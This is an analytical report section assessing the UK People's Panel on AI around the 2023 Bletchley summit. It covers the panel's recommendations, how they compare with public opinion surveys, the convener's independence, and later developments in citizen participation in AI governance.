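In their Friday morning review, the members gave one verdict on the summit and the Fringe together, so it is not always clear which of the two they had in mind. They were glad to hear:

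- a focus on the creative industries, education, jobs and elections
- the Bletchley Declaration's acknowledgement that AI safety matters, and comparisons with safety systems in the nuclear and airline industries
- the need for regulation, and an emphasis on governance
- the politics of AI, and the fact that not everyone thinks it is a good idea

They wanted to hear more about:

- AI and climate, with a meaningful focus
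- the power that technologists hold, and who should have power
- current harms, particularly through social media
- practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction
- how to involve citizens, and democracy at all levels

The recommendations include only some of these wishes. Citizen involvement recurs throughout the list, and social media addiction appears as an example under awareness raising. The recommendations do not mention climate, although members had found the examples of AI uses for climate at the Fringe very limited. They also contain no specific measure against weapons of mass destruction.

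Like the signatories of the open letter, the panel wanted more attention to present harms, the power of the technology industry and the people AI affects. The signatories' examples of harm were firing by algorithm, unfair lending and police surveillance, while panel members talked more about social media, including its effects on mental health and the spread of misinformation.

The signatories and the panel members differed most on extreme risks. The signatories thought the summit's agenda leaned too heavily on speculative dangers. The members welcomed the Declaration's stress on safety and complained that they had not heard enough about practical protection from weapons of mass destruction. They listed this concern alongside social media harms, without asking for either to take priority. This is sensible because the two problems need different measures, such as rules on social media algorithms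 and tests for dangerous AI capabilities like helping someone build a biological weapon.

The disagreement is also some evidence that the organisers did not dictate the results, since the members departed from a position Connected by Data had taken publicly that week. The points of agreement are harder to interpret, because the members could have reached them independently or picked them up from the organisers and speakers.

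### How the wider public compares

Recent surveys show how far the public shares the panel's wish for regulation. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 506 employers and a representative sample of 2,000 people across the UK in April 2026. Respondents chose one statement from each opposing pair or said they did not know.

| Statement | Public: agree | Public: prefer the opposite | Employers: agree | Employers: prefer the opposite |
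|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if this slows development | 66% | 13% | 66% | 29% |
| Government should guarantee retraining for workers whom AI displaces | 53% | 27% | 51% | 43% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a tax for retraining | 53% | 21% | 49% | 43% |

The panel's call for regulation has wide support, and even employers preferred close regulation by more than two to one. Support for a retraining tax is weaker, with a quarter of the public undecided. The survey question also described a tax on companies that replace workers, whereas the panel had suggested only contributions from employers.

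"Closely regulated" is not quite the same as binding law with penalties. The Ada Lovelace Institute's national survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, comes closer to the panel's demand, as 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

Both surveys came after the panel, and opinion may have changed in between. But the panel's view was not unusual in 2023. Field Reid and colleagues, writing the week before the panel met in London, drew on 14 representative surveys and nine deliberative exercises, among other research. They found consistent demand for independent regulation with "teeth", a word the AI Fringe paper also used for the panel's view.

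A sample of 2,000 gives the 66% figure a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, but the figure does not show which rules people want or what they would give up for them. Deliberation can help show both. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes workshops with 78 people on AI in health care in spring 2026. Participants wanted strict requirements for AI involved in diagnosis but accepted lighter ones for administrative tasks, as long as robust oversight remained. They generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) presents findings from a UK-wide deliberation alongside national polling, so readers can see both people's reasons and the level of support.

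The panel and the public seem to differ more in how hopeful they are about AI. King's College London found that only 24% of the public thought AI was positive for humanity, and 41% were afraid of it. The panel members' greater optimism is evidence of how some people respond after several days of learning and discussion, but it is a poor guide to the views of people who haven't had that experience.

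## How well the panel worked and what followed

After the panel, Connected by Data argued that members of the public can understand AI "quickly, for relatively little cost, and with meaningful outcomes". Most of the published evidence for this comes from people who ran, advised or attended the panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute funded an independent evaluation, but this assessment does not use it and is based largely on the organisers' bulletins and articles.

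### What newcomers could contribute

According to the AI Fringe paper, people who knew little about AI on Monday could, by Friday, add insights and recommendations that the debate would otherwise have lacked. (They actually started in London on the Tuesday.)

There is fairly good evidence that newcomers can learn enough to take part. In Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, Margaret Colling, a panel member and retired librarian, said she would never have expected to have "any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject. Richard Milne of Cambridge's Kavli Centre, who sat on the advisory group, said listeners are often surprised by how insightful the public's questions are. He thought the questions were insightful because the conversation is really about people's lives, on which they are the experts. Janet, another member, recalled someone telling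 the panel that ordinary citizens can't understand the technology. She answered that they could still ask what its value was and whether society wanted it.

Some members could already explain how AI works when they joined, so the recommendations don't show what complete beginners would have produced. Connected by Data also accepted that the public may not immediately understand how algorithms are coded. Such knowledge matters far more for judging whether a developer has tested a frontier model properly than for deciding whether a school should use a chatbot.

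The evidence that the panel added something new is weaker. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told the members that theirs was the most important AI event of his week. But he also said, in remarks Davies published, that some of their points were already "very much part of the debate". He thought their crucial point was the need to involve people, a point the open letter had also made. Another attendee picked out the recommendation on work because it was "specific and tangible with training and taxes".

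The panel may have had more effect on how experts talked. One attendee said that listening to 11 people from ordinary life had made them realise "how in the weeds we get". Davies similarly argued, in a talk summarised in Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), that letting a different audience into the room changes the arguments that policymakers and experts use. These reactions are encouraging, but they do not show that anyone later changed a policy or a product. The organisers also chose which reactions to publish, and the speakers were responding to panel members sitting in front of them.

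### Speed and cost

Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that a six-week project would be too short for proper deliberation. She later said that she had kept closely to the principles of deliberation, that the speed had created momentum and that the intensity of the week had helped members trust each other. She was trying to bring "lightning deliberation" into other work. Her change of mind carries some weight because she had experience of slower processes, although she was judging her own work.

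Open Future reported that the panel had a higher target for retirees because they were available for in-person events at short notice. Four days in London are hard to arrange for someone with a job or small children. This matters for the recommendation on retraining, since people still in work have the most to gain or lose from it.

The panel was also quick because it could use an existing event, the Fringe, which already had speakers and rooms. Open Future called the Fringe's budget and set-up critical to the model. A panel on a new bill would have to find its own witnesses.

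Six weeks is still short enough for a panel to report while Parliament is considering a bill. But at Bletchley, governments had agreed the declaration two days before the panel presented its recommendations. The recommendations could influence the next summit but came too late for that one. For the public to influence a summit's agenda, organisers would need to convene a panel some months beforehand.

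Connected by Data said that a deliberative review "isn't free" but takes a small percentage of an event's total budget. The organisers' bulletins and articles do not give the cost of the panel or the Fringe, so outsiders cannot check this. A small share of a large budget may also be a large amount per member, once it covers recruitment, professional facilitation and travel from across England. The percentage helps a conference host decide whether to add a panel, but a council or charity without a conference would need to know the full cost.

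### No promise of a reply

The AI Fringe paper concedes that "no one group can speak for the entire public", and a small, opt-in panel was less able to do so than most. Nobody in government had promised to respond, which would have been a problem even for a larger panel recruited by post.

The People's Panel had no official outlet like Oregon's voters' pamphlet. Its session with an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) did not commit the department to anything. Davies could only ask the audience for commitments and promise to collate the answers for the members.

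Open Future found it hard to imagine such assemblies' recommendations having a direct political impact. It saw more value in the contact they create between the public, experts and people with power. This is a reasonable defence of holding a panel, but a modest one, since the panel's members had asked for citizens to be at the heart of decision-making.

In March 2024 Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Alan Turing Institute's annual conference that she was not aware of any consultation process that would give citizens meaningful engagement on science and technology, but that it would be "very interesting" if there was one, Computer Weekly reported. James Scott, an adviser in the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, said that engagement is often superficial and comes after the key decisions. The People's Panel also took place after the key decisions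 had been made.

### The convener's independence

Connected by Data campaigns for public participation, and it criticised the summit in the same week that it convened the panel. Several of the panel's recommendations then called for public participation, a result from which the organisation stood to benefit. In early 2024, its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* urged event organisers to hold deliberative reviews and sponsors to pay for them, and invited readers to commission one. Connected by Data also edited the panel's chapter in the AI Fringe paper, which argues for public participation in all future AI safety summits, though the members' seven recommendations do not mention summits.

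These facts raise a question about independence, but they are not evidence that anyone steered the members. As precautions, the organisers had separate organisations run the lottery and the discussions, involved others through an advisory group, and had someone outside the team evaluate the process.

Despite the precautions, the organisers set the members' tasks, including the one that invited ideas on public involvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for the evaluation, also had a representative on the advisory group. A convener with no position on public participation would remove much of the doubt, and so would letting members choose some of their own witnesses, as Oregon does.

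### What the members did next

The organisers had not planned to keep the panel going, but they were struck by the members' enthusiasm and agreed to support monthly Zoom meetings until the end of March 2024. The members used the meetings to share news and discuss whether recent developments in AI were affecting the places where they lived.

On 6 December 2023, Janet and Sharif spoke at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit. The agenda (techUK, 2023) gave the panel half an hour right after the welcome, before a Microsoft keynote, and called it "an experiment in public engagement". In January Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, and several members joined a Connected by Data workshop on technology in schools. Margaret was on the programme for the Turing Institute's conference in March. The panel gave its members a chance to be heard, mostly by audiences already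 interested in AI policy.

Margaret, Sharif and Adam, apparently the same people who had sat on the People's Panel, later joined a six-person advisory panel for Public Voices in AI. This £1 million, publicly funded project ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and aimed to bring public views into AI research and policy. Its team commissioned Connected by Data to run the advisory panel. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the commission followed the success of the People's Panel.

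They discussed which uses of AI a survey should ask about, pointed out communities that proposed research had missed, and commented on guidance for public engagement. In November 2024 they gave DSIT officials their views on early designs for a new digital centre of government. Connected by Data does not report what the officials changed as a result. The project had recruited the six from applicants with experience of public engagement on AI, which made them useful advisers but less typical of the public than a group chosen by lottery.

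Let's Talk AI, a campaign the University of Sheffield launched in spring 2026, most clearly continues the recommendation on raising awareness. It uses digital comics on social media and at bus stops to explain AI in the media, in schools and in everyday life. Colling, one of its leading advocates, suggested the bus stops to reach people who do not go to conferences or webinars. Susan Oman, who leads the campaign, says in Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* that there is "a clear line of impact" from the campaign back to the People's Panel.

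Oman has worked closely with Connected by Data, so she is not a neutral source, but Colling's role is good evidence of a link. However, the campaign falls far short of the society-wide awareness raising that the panel wanted. It began as a pilot in three places, funded by a research council, and both women were still asking the government to back a national version.

### From one panel to a Citizens' Track

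In September 2024 Connected by Data published a report on how people around the world could deliberate about AI. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, drew on interviews and workshops from that summer and set out five options:

- deliberative reviews of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- dialogues held in many places around the world
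- a collective intelligence process that uses technology to gather views
- adding AI to the agenda of other deliberative exercises

The report weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each option, so it does not treat the People's Panel as a model for everything. One weakness of a review, as the panel had already shown, is that it depends on somebody else's timetable and choice of subjects. An independent assembly could set its own agenda but would have no host event to supply speakers, an audience or money.

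Others questioned whether a global assembly should come first. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argued in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* for building capacity closer to the communities where organisations deploy AI. Tennison and Davies had made a similar case after the panel, arguing that the details of each use matter. For example, people may accept software that sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, but reject it if it leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. Local groups can judge such cases well, but they have little influence over a company that sells the same model in many countries.

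The Citizens' Track, a proposal that Davies and three co-authors published in July 2026, tries to connect the two levels. Community assemblies would discuss AI locally, and their findings would feed into international meetings. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* asks the leaders of those meetings to create "docking points", where they would hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations. This addresses the main weakness of the People's Panel, since people with power would have agreed in advance to listen. The duty to engage is still weak, because governments could meet it by holding a session and changing nothing, unless they also had to publish a response to each proposal.

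The supporting evidence is in the PAVE Case Book, a collection of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI from the previous five years. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that they involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. That is an average of about 2,500 per exercise, so most participants probably did something much less demanding than four days of discussion. Organisations often ask the public about AI, but these figures don't measure how often they act on the answers.

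In later notes for Connected by Data, Davies listed the People's Panel among several earlier projects that the Citizens' Track builds on. This documents the panel's influence, but mainly on its own organisers' work. The proposal's future is also uncertain. Davies wrote that its next steps had no dedicated budget, and Connected by Data is due to close. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) explained that she had always intended the organisation to last no more than five years.

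### Later summits

At the end of the panel's week, Davies asked whether the public could have a greater role in setting the agenda for the next summits, in South Korea and France. None of the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi appears to have had a comparable citizens' review.

The closest event to the People's Panel that Connected by Data later organised was the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, held around the Paris summit in 2025 and again in New Delhi in February 2026. The second edition covered more than 90 studies and projects and was linked to an official pre-summit event. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute called it the only participatory, community-led space for issues missing from the main agenda. But attendees were mostly researchers and practitioners who study public participation, and they were not chosen by lottery to judge the summit.

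Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the date in July 2026, he also called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). In practice that term often means governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, most of which were also at Bletchley. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Switzerland wanted to emphasise participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries. Such participation could give a country better access to AI without giving its citizens any say over it.

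The early preparations followed the familiar pattern of an invitation-only roundtable, held in April 2026, and an open call for written submissions (Digital Watch, *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*). However, the Swiss foreign ministry has contributed seed funding to the Citizens' Track, and in July 2026 the track's supporters met at the UN in Geneva to plan how to link it to the summit. This is more official support than the British government gave the People's Panel, but it is not a commitment to give citizens a place in the programme.

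Money need not prevent a citizens' review of the 2027 Geneva summit. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Switzerland plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit, so each 1% set aside for a review would provide about 60,000 francs. The country also has recent experience with citizens' assemblies. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025, though they were not reviewing a summit.

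### Public participation in the UK

British officials have since consulted the public about AI in several ways. The strongest evidence that consultation had an effect comes from schools. In autumn 2025 Connected by Data worked with the Department for Education on discussions about generative AI among more than 1,000 students in 23 settings. In January 2026 the department published updated safety standards for AI products in schools. Fay Skevington, a department official, said the students' views had "directly informed" the standards.

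No published account traces that exercise to the People's Panel. The students discussed one subject, and the department that would write the standards had helped to pay for the discussions, whereas the panel discussed almost everything about AI and addressed its recommendations to anyone willing to consider them. Connected by Data later concluded from its work that deliberation is most effective when it deals with an issue or tool relevant to the participants.

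The government has been less consistent elsewhere. It planned a large public panel on digital ID for May to July 2026, with Tennison on the oversight board. DSIT also supported a public dialogue on AI skills, although *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) states that its findings do not represent government policy. But according to Connected by Data, the government launched its AI Skills Hub in early 2026 without involving community groups. More than 100 people and organisations signed a letter of protest, and they had not received a reply when the annual report came out.

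Connected by Data's listed achievements for 2025–26 include product standards, an ethics framework for government and seats on advisory bodies, but not the binding AI law that panel members had wanted. The annual report's discussion of the panel's own "ripples" names Public Voices in AI and Let's Talk AI, but not the retraining pot, the flight recorder or the global governing body.
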